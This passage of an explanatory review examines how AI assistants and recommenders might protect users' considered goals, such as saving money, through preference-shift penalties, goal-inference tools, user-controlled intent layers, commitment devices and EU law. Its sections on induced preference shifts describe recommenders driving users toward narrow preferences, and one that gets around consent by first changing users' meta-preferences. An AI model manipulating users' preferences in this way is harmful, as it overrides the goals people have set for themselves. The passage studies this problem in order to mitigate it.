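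General instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably fix this. But when Dey and colleagues told a model which approach to use on a particular turn, it used that approach 95% of the time. This suggests using a separate rule to determine when to ask about thrift, and using the model only to word the question.

The models usually erred by relying on an old preference for too long. That error would preserve Ana's goal of thrift, even after she had truly dropped it. Most of the dialogues also did not resemble a series of refusals. In the main example, someone who prefers savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries. No one has tested whether a month of declined suggestions should prompt a question, or whether people would tolerate being asked.

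### Whether people come back

If clicks are too impulsive, a system could learn from slower behaviour. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring how useful a session was from whether the user later returns to the platform. They build on the two-system model by Kleinberg and colleagues and assume that both impulse and reflection can bring a user back. The impulse fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer. The user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

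$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ \alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline rate and each $t'$ is the time of a past visit. That visit triggers $\alpha_1$ extra visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate $\beta_1$, which is larger than $\beta_2$, the rate at which the usefulness effect fades.

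A mostly moreish session might have $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$. With the fading rates from the experiments, 4 and 1, impulse adds 1.6 to the visit rate right after the session and usefulness adds 0.1. One unit of time later they add about 0.03 and 0.04, and after two units almost all of the remaining effect comes from usefulness. The timing of return visits can therefore help distinguish usefulness from impulse, which the total amount of use can't do.

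Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. An assistant that adapts to its log of visits would violate the second condition. The only tests use synthetic data. *System-2 Recommenders* reports that recommending by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility in the simulation, while recommending by engagement achieved almost half as much when impulse and usefulness conflicted even slightly. One of the experiments used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that much data, though a platform could pool data from people it believes to be similar.

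A user may keep returning to an assistant without endorsing what it does. Agarwal and colleagues don't model long-term addiction, and they accept that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They expect return visits to be a better signal than clicks on average, because other studies have found that usefulness and long-term retention go together. But Ana has three goals, and a single return rate can't show how well the assistant serves each one. She may come back every day because the assistant is convenient, whatever has happened to thrift. If the assistant served thrift well, she might order less and visit less often, which this method would count against it.

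### Penalising the changes a system causes

The rules so far mainly protect the record. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to limit user change as well, by estimating how a new recommender would alter people before a company releases it. (Carroll also led the later work on changing reward functions.) Their method compares the predicted change with a "natural" one, which they estimate in three steps:

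1. They collect the lists that past users saw and the items those users chose.
2. They train a model to infer each user's changing preferences from these data, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. They use the model to simulate the same users with a recommender that picks items at random. The path their preferences take is the natural one.

During training, the new recommender earns reward for how well each item it chooses suits the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had by then on the natural path. If it makes Ana love fast delivery, it earns more reward for suiting her current preferences but less for suiting the other two.

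Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences could change. The results below are for recommenders trained to maximise long-term reward, with direct access to the simulated users.

| How well the chosen items suited | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
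| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards one narrow set of preferences. With it, users' preferences stayed much closer to where they began. The higher sum is unsurprising, since the penalised recommender trained on that measure. The method also worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, which is more encouraging. There it scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% in the first comparison and 14% in the second, losses that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that changing people would be rewarded, and that real preferences are more complicated.

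The main objection concerns the baseline. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, and that no analysis of causes can distinguish these from unwelcome ones. The system would need information about people's *meta-preferences*, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that slowly brought this about would help that researcher, but the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

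A random list isn't neutral either. If nine in ten of the shops in Ana's city are expensive, a random list will mostly show her expensive shops, and whatever she comes to want will count as natural. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare her with a version of herself who could consider everything available and fully control how her preferences developed, but they use random lists because nobody can collect data on such a person. Choosing random lists, last year's list, or an even split between cheap and fast as the baseline is a judgement about which influences on Ana are acceptable.

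Ashton and Franklin propose that the system warn users how a recommendation might change them and ask for their consent. It could also show them what it has inferred. If the assistant inferred that Ana doesn't care about prices and she disagreed, it would treat her recent orders as an anomaly. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around this by first changing people's meta-preferences.

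### Recommendations that leave preferences where they started

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, ask whether a system can keep making personalised recommendations without moving the user's preferences at all. They represent the user's preferences $p_t$ and each item $q$ as arrows of length 1. After each recommendation, the preferences move according to

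$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

The product $p_t^\top q_t$ is positive if the user likes the item and negative otherwise, so the user moves towards what they like and away from what they dislike. The step size $\eta_t$ controls how far they move.

In this model it is almost trivially easy to please users. A system can pick any item they slightly like and repeat it until they love it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore measure success by how close preferences stay to the starting point $p_0$. The total shortfall after $T$ rounds, called *regret*, is

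$$R(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(1 - p_t^\top p_0\right)$$

Suppose Ana's preferences point at 45 degrees, halfway between convenience at 0 and thrift at 90. The assistant has one fairly convenient item at 15 degrees and one fairly thrifty item at 75. If it always recommends the convenient one, her preferences end up at 15 degrees. Every further round then adds 0.134 to the regret, so regret grows linearly with time. This happens even if the assistant always recommends the item closest to her preferences, unless that item matches them exactly.

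If the assistant picks between the two items at random with equal chances, their pulls balance at 45 degrees. In general, the algorithm looks for probabilities $\alpha_i$ that make $p_0$ the dominant eigenvector of

$$\Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

which is roughly the direction in which the mix pulls hardest. With such a mix, Dean and Morgenstern prove that regret is very likely to grow only with the logarithm of time. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million would then roughly double it instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

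The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The system knows the user's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show when it could in principle work them out from the user's reactions, but leave an algorithm for noisy reactions to future work.
- Each recommendation affects the user less than the one before.
- The available items are varied enough to balance around $p_0$, and the ones in the mix don't point in opposing directions.

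The last condition is stricter than it looks. If the assistant had only a purely convenient item at 0 degrees and a purely thrifty one at 90, an equal mix would have no dominant direction and the guarantee would fail. The assistant needs suggestions that serve both goals to some degree, such as a cheap shop that delivers. The constants are very large. With the largest value the proof allows, the guaranteed ceiling on regret in Ana's example is in the billions, so the theorem describes how regret grows but can't predict the outcome for one shopper. There is no test with users or real data.

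The algorithm also preserves whatever preferences the user had at the start. In the model, preferences are what people respond well to, so if Ana already had a weakness for one-tap orders in January, the algorithm would maintain it. Derek's AI had the same fault when it held him to his first ambition of being a poet.

### Who pays for the lost acceptances?

Most of these rules reduce the number of suggestions that people accept, and much of the resulting loss falls on the company that makes the assistant. Suppose the company earns a 10% commission on fast dinners at $25 and cheap ones at $10. Per 100 suggestions, it makes $150 if the assistant serves convenience alone and $124 with a 20% floor for thrift. Its income falls by 17%, more than the 13% fall in acceptances, because the acceptances it gains are for cheaper dinners. Ana spends $260 less. She has to deal with more suggestions she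 doesn't want, but she may be glad to have missed some of the fast dinners.

The floor would fail an ordinary A/B test of acceptance rates within days. According to Franklin and colleagues, commercial recommenders are built with the platform's interest in mind, and companies have largely abandoned systems that include users' ratings because these predict behaviour less accurately. An assistant that protects thrift will look worse by the same standard, because it deliberately makes suggestions that Ana will probably refuse.

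A subscription would weaken the conflict, because the company would then lose money only if Ana left, though she might. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated a social media feed with two modules, one rewarded when users accepted recommendations and the other when they stayed away, in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. Addictive use fell, but over time many users abandoned the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, addictive use fell substantially and engagement held up. If real users behaved like that, a company could afford to protect people from overuse.

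Thrift is a harder case, because the company may earn less from Ana even if she stays for years. A company that adopts a floor on its own also risks losing her to a rival with a one-tap order button. She could switch on a Wednesday when she is tired, even if she still thinks on Sunday that the floor was a good idea.

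## Can asking users, or letting them bind themselves, protect endorsed goals?

If Ana values thrift on Sunday and presses the one-tap order button on Wednesday, an assistant could help her in two ways. It could find out what she thinks on Sunday and keep a record that Wednesday's orders can't overwrite, or it could let her settle some of Wednesday's choices in advance. Either way, she first has to know her goals and put them into words, which many people find hard.

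### Working out what someone is trying to do

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a system guess what a person is trying to do and having the person correct it. Their software, Tempo, takes screenshots of a person's computer, and language models sort what the screenshots show into four levels. *Operations* are single events, such as a click or a search. Operations make up *actions*, actions make up recurring *activities*, and activities serve *strivings*, which are pursuits that outlast any one project. If Ana compared two electricity tariffs, that would be an action. It might belong to an activity such as cutting household bills, and serve a striving to build up savings.

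Before Tempo starts monitoring, the user answers twelve questions about their roles, stresses and priorities in areas that include health and money. Later they can reword, merge, move or delete what Tempo has inferred. Tempo marks those edits and blocks the model from changing them without the user's approval, so the model couldn't rewrite a goal that Ana had put in her own words just because she acted against it for a month.

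Nineteen people joined a week-long trial, and 14 produced enough data to analyse. They rated the strivings without knowing which version of the system had written each one. Participants rated 80% of strivings as accurate when Tempo had used their self-description and 79% when it hadn't. But they thought 87% of the strivings written with the self-description reflected their priorities, and not just what they happened to do, compared with 73% of those written without it. The sample is tiny, but this is fairly direct evidence that asking people provides information about their priorities that observing their behaviour misses.

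The trial also showed how asking can go wrong. Several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they liked what they read. Sapkota and colleagues compare this to the Barnum effect, in which people take a vague personality description to be uniquely about them. Ana would probably approve of "working towards a secure future", but so would nearly everyone else. Other participants could tell that a striving was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted the system to offer alternatives. Being watched also led one participant to work harder than usual and another to block WhatsApp. Such changes would spoil a study of habits. They are less clearly a problem for a study of endorsed goals, since people who know they are being watched may act more like the person they want to be, though they may also act more like the person they want others to see.

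A second system, *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), goes further beyond what people do. A language model groups observations that recur or conflict, infers a motive behind each group, and then repeats the process on the inferences. One observation can support several inferences, so the structure forms a lattice. In the paper's example, a student gets ChatGPT to do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that copied her habits would offer to do more homework, but one that noticed the conflict might set aside time for her to study.

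In the first of two studies, nine people gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. For revealing something important about who they are, they rated the lattice's statements 1.17 and the mostly factual statements from an earlier method −0.37. The lattice's statements scored a little lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72, though that difference could be due to chance. In the second study, 12 people rated 140 actions that an agent might take for them. Actions guided by the lattice scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, and actions guided only by facts about the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

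That last result is encouraging, because most ways of protecting thrift make life somewhat less convenient for Ana. But the tasks were things like writing a project report, where a better plan may require no extra sacrifice and nobody had to give up a comfort like a hot dinner.

The lattice also made a mistake that a system counting clicks couldn't make. It inferred that one participant's cooking with friends conflicted with his research, and implied that the cooking was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, although he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to involve users more, but they only asked people to rate the inferences and didn't test whether correcting the inferences helped.

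Neither study measured endorsement directly. Ana might recognise that she orders from the fast shop to reward herself after a late shift, and rate that statement as deep and accurate, without wanting the motive to guide her shopping. Tempo's question about priorities comes closer to measuring endorsement. Neither trial lasted long enough to see a goal fade, but Sapkota and colleagues built a prototype coach that looks for strivings that are losing momentum. They report only the first author's experience with it. When the first author neglected people back home before a deadline, the coach pointed this out and suggested a 15-minute call. It treated the decline as something to raise with the user, whereas benchmarks for assistant memory tend to treat it as the end of a preference.

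Privacy is an awkward goal to discover this way, because Ana would have to let software take screenshots for days to teach either system that she values it. Sapkota and colleagues advise protecting the resulting hierarchy as carefully as a password, because it reveals more than any one screenshot.

### Can an assistant trust the answers?

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human Bias in Algorithm Design*, argue that algorithms trained on behaviour pick up people's psychological biases. But stated preferences are also biased, for example towards answers that sound good, so an assistant that replaced the acceptance log with a questionnaire might only be replacing one distorted record with another.

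The best reply is that the assistant can use an answer without believing all of it. Ana's statement that she values thrift is decent evidence that thrift belongs on the list of goals, but poor evidence that it should have exactly half the weight. A sensible assistant would estimate the weight another way, for example by showing her what she spent last month and asking which purchases she would make again. This doesn't defeat the objection, because Tempo's participants could see the evidence for each striving and some still approved the flattering ones unread. Answers are more credible when giving them requires a sacrifice, which is one reason to consider commitments.

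Careless answers are easier to deal with. Suppose the assistant asks every month whether saving still matters and drops thrift the first time Ana says no. If she taps the wrong button 5% of the time, the chance that she loses the goal by accident within a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If the assistant asks again on another day before dropping a goal, the chance of losing it by accident falls to 0.25% per monthly question, or 3% over the year. Someone who really has given up on saving has to say so twice, which is a small inconvenience. These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent, and they won't be if Ana always taps whichever button is on the left, so the assistant should also vary the layout. It should never count silence as a yes or a no. With those precautions, the assistant can keep asking despite careless answers, as long as it asks rarely and checks.

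### A layer of goals that the user controls

If Ana does give good answers, they need to be stored somewhere. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "user-controlled intent layer" between a person and the services an assistant deals with. The layer would hold instructions: goals, temporary exclusions, trade-offs that depend on the situation, and limits on what the assistant may do without asking. The paper distinguishes it from two kinds of profile. A shop or a feed builds a *platform profile* to predict behaviour, and users can hardly read it. A chatbot's memory is an *LLM profile*, which users can read and correct but which still mainly describes them.

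Liu and colleagues want each entry to have a structured part that records its scope, duration, source and confidence, because plain language is hard to compute with reliably. Ana's might read *keep groceries under $600 a month; set by Ana on 4 January; applies until she changes it*. Another might read *prefers fast delivery on weekdays; inferred from orders; medium confidence*. The second entry could then affect how the assistant tries to save her money without overriding that goal. Ana could also take the layer to another assistant, which would make it harder for a rival with a one-tap button to start her with a blank record.

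The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has tested it on users. It also leaves open the hardest decision, which is what an assistant should serve when immediate attraction, explicit instructions, inferred well-being and earlier commitments conflict. Liu and colleagues raise this question and call it a normative problem, not just a technical one. An intent layer would let Ana record that Sunday's decision outranks Wednesday's, but it wouldn't settle whether Sunday's decision should take priority.

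Commercial pressure may be a more immediate threat. If an assistant shows one or two options instead of a page of results, companies will pay a lot to be among them. Liu and colleagues suggest that promotion should never override a limit the user has set, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

### Showing people their own habits

Anthropic already offers a much simpler aid to reflection. Its *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard that summarises what a person has used its chatbot Claude for over the past one, three, six or twelve months. The dashboard also shows questions, such as what the person wants to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Users can set quiet hours or ask for a reminder to take a break, and they can dismiss either.

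The question about what to keep doing is a good way to find an endorsed goal, because it reminds people what they give up to keep it. But the tool covers how someone uses Claude, not goals such as thrift. Anthropic also promises that the insights stay in the reflection and aren't used for anything else. This protects privacy, but it means that users can't use the dashboard to correct what the assistant believes about them. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude creates the summary only when the user opens its page. Someone whose goal has faded without their noticing has little reason to open it.

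An assistant could take the initiative instead, but then it might nag, and few people want it to disapprove of their choices. A reminder is less likely to sound moralising if it reports a fact about a limit the person set, such as "you've spent $410 of your $600", and lets them judge it. Ana should also be able to choose how often she hears it. The complaint about nagging is weak if she asked for the reminder and can turn it off, but much stronger if the assistant inferred the goal by itself, as it did with the man who liked cooking with his friends.

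### Promising to save later

Self-binding goes further than reminders, and the best evidence for it concerns saving money. Thaler and Benartzi (2004) designed a pension plan, *Save More Tomorrow*, in which employees agree now to save part of their future pay rises. Suppose Ana earns $3,000 a month and saves 3.5% of it, which leaves her $2,895. When she gets a 3% rise, her saving rate goes up to 5.5%, which leaves her $2,920. She saves more without her spending money falling, and she can leave the plan whenever she likes.

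In the first company to use the plan, 78% of employees offered it joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it at the fourth pay rise. Over 40 months, participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% of income to 13.6%. The company didn't choose participants at random, so some might have saved more anyway. Still, their average rate nearly quadrupled, and employees who hadn't joined did not raise their saving in the same way when their pay went up.

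The plan makes use of present bias, since people who put too little weight on the future find it easy to promise a sacrifice next year. Inertia then keeps them in the plan. Inertia may be as bad a guide to their values as impulse, but the participants did choose the plan when nothing tempted them to refuse it.

Automatic saving increases seem to work better when people choose them. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied pension plans that raise saving rates automatically unless employees opt out. Only 40% of employees with this default accepted the first increase, and more opted out later. People also changed jobs and withdrew their savings when they left. In the long run, the automatic increases added just 0.3% of income to saving. These employees aren't directly comparable to those who signed up for Save More Tomorrow, who were presumably keener on saving.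 But an assistant's maker shouldn't assume that switching on a thrift setting for everybody would have the same effect as Save More Tomorrow had on its volunteers.

### Locking money away

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a much stricter commitment with a rural bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*). Their SEED account ("Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits") paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. The only difference was that customers couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area.

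The researchers offered the account to a randomly chosen half of the bank clients in the study. Another quarter got a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the rest received neither. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted its restriction, even though it earned them no extra interest. Women who were impatient about rewards today but patient about the same trade-off six months away were 15.8 percentage points more likely to accept, although the statistical evidence for this is modest. These women's answers most resemble Ana's behavior on Sundays and Wednesdays.

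After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in the group that heard nothing. The difference was about four-fifths of what the clients had held at the start. The average includes everyone who turned the account down. If the whole gain came from the 202 people who opened one, it was about 1,700 pesos ($34) each.

The 411-peso effect is significant only at the 10% level, and the gain over clients who got only the encouraging visit could be chance. The evidence is clearer on a measure that a few big savers can't distort: clients offered the lock were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings than those who got the visit. So the lock probably had an effect that encouragement alone doesn't explain.

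Half of the accounts received no deposits after the first, and only six of the 62 customers who had set a target amount reached it within the year. But when 110 of the accounts with a target date matured, the owners of 109 left the money in the account. They might have forgotten about it, but their leaving it there doesn't suggest that they resented the lock.

### When people commit badly

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) offered low-income Filipinos one of two commitment accounts. One worked like SEED. The other required regular deposits, and customers chose how much they would forfeit to charity if they stopped. Everyone, including the control group, had already received an ordinary account and help with a savings plan.

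| Account | Share who took it up | Gain in average savings over the control group | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals before a goal | 42% | 148 pesos | 79% made no further deposits |
| Regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | 585 pesos | 55% defaulted |

The stricter account raised average savings four times as much, yet most of the people who signed up for it lost money to penalties of about a day's wage. Nearly all the customers either stopped right after the first deposit or finished the whole plan, a pattern that bad luck alone wouldn't produce. John's explanation is that people knew they had a problem but underestimated it. Four in five chose the smallest penalty on offer, which was too weak to keep many of them saving.

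For Ana's assistant, the three experiments suggest letting people commit in advance to something that requires little of them today. The evidence is less clear on whether leaving should be easy. Save More Tomorrow let people leave freely, and most stayed. SEED locked people in, so it can't support an easy exit. John's customers could leave for a day's wage, and did.

The difference may lie in what happens when people do nothing. Employees in Save More Tomorrow kept saving unless they acted to stop, while the Filipino savers had to keep making deposits. (The bank offered automatic transfers into SEED accounts, but only two of the 202 customers wanted them.) An easy exit is therefore safest when inaction keeps the commitment going. If Ana sets a spending cap that the assistant applies by itself, the cap stays in place until she removes it. If she only promises to pick the cheap shop, she has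 to follow through every Wednesday, when doing so is hardest.

Even with a good commitment scheme, an assistant that protected only the goals people had formally bound themselves to would miss most of its users. More than seven in ten clients turned SEED down. Some had no self-control problem, and others probably had one without knowing it. The experiments also didn't cover privacy, where a lapse is harder to repair. Ana can save more next month, but she can't take back a year of location data.

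The most serious objection to holding people to their old goals is that it is paternalistic. The usual reply is that Ana set the limit herself, so nobody is imposing anything on her. That is true in January, but by June she may have had a child or a pay rise, and the assistant would then be enforcing a limit she chose in different circumstances. The reply fails completely if the assistant inferred the goal, because then she never bound herself to anything.

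Making users wait before they can loosen a limit would answer much of the objection. Ana could tighten a limit at once, but loosening it would take effect a week later. Both the fast dinner and the savings would then lie in the future, so on Wednesday she would choose as she does on Sunday and keep the limit. If she had really changed her mind, she would loosen it and lose only a week. She would still need a way around the delay in an emergency. No one seems to have tested a delay like this in a personal assistant, and some people would find even a week insulting. The objection still holds against permanent locks and limits that users didn't choose, but it has little force against a limit that Ana set herself and can drop with a week's notice.

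### Using the assistant less

Ana could also protect her values without any help from the assistant, by accepting fewer of its suggestions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who do this because they know that what they consume changes them. A person's opinion lies between −1 and 1. Write $s$ for where it began, $x$ for where it is now and $u$ for the recommendation. The next opinion is then

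$$x_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} u + a(s-u) + b(x-u) & \text{after accepting} \\[4pt] \dfrac{as + bx}{a+b} & \text{after refusing} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the pull of the original opinion and $b$ the pull of the latest one. An opinion of 1 means caring only about thrift, and −1 means caring only about convenience. Ana starts at 1, the assistant suggests −1 every day, and we set $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$. If she accepts every suggestion, she settles at −0.25. One refusal then moves her back to 0.5, and a second to 0.8.

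The most practical strategy Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study is for the person to divide time into blocks, accepting suggestions at the start of each block and refusing them at the end. If they have drifted too far by the end of a block, they accept fewer in the next one. If Ana uses weeks as blocks and tolerates a drift of 0.3, she would cut back from seven acceptances to six, then to five, and stay there. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this strategy keeps long-run drift within the chosen limit, and that it can leave people better off than accepting everything if they care enough about staying as they were.

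But the guarantee applies at the end of each block. In this example, Ana is back near −0.25 by the fifth day of every week and recovers to 0.8 during the two days off. She would pass her own check each Sunday even though she prefers convenience for most of the week.

The model also assumes that people return to their original opinion whenever they stop accepting, but real users may not. Switching off the ranked feed on X, for example, didn't measurably change people's political views. The strategy also requires Ana to notice how far she has drifted, which is difficult if her standards have drifted too. A dated note of what she said in January would help more than her memory. Only theory and simulations support the model, so it shows that cutting back could work for people who recover quickly, not that it does.

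### What European law requires

Ana could set her own limits more easily if companies had to respect them. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters that determine what their recommender systems show users and any options for changing them. A platform with several options must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the ranked content appears. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict traits such as a person's interests.

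A Dutch case tested whether a platform may reset such an option after a user chooses it. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta didn't display it prominently, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after users closed them. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach for each type of content and to keep the user's choice (DLA Piper, 2025). The judge held that a choice that doesn't persist "runs counter to the purpose of the DSA" (quoted in EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*).

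Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026 and also appealed (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). The Court of Appeal ruled against it on 10 March (Bits of Freedom, 2026) and raised the maximum penalty for not complying from €5 million to €10 million (Digital Watch, *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*).

The ruling concerns the same weakness that self-binding tries to fix. When a setting resets every time the app closes, the user has to make the same decision hundreds of times, always with the profiled feed already on the screen. If the setting persists, they can decide once, away from the feed, and still change it later.

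Whether any of this covers Ana's assistant depends on the Act's definitions and seems unsettled. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and also spreads it to the public, as a social network or a marketplace for outside sellers does. An assistant that privately suggests dinner to one person probably isn't an online platform, in which case Article 27 wouldn't apply to it. An assistant built into a large marketplace is more likely to count as part of that marketplace's recommender system. One that searches the web might come under Article 38 if regulators treated it as a very large search engine.

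Even then, Article 38 would entitle Ana only to suggestions that ignore her profile. This would stop her late-night orders from shaping what she sees, but she could choose only between an assistant that learns from everything she accepts and one that doesn't use a profile of her. Neither article would entitle her to an assistant that follows the goals she has set, such as saving money.
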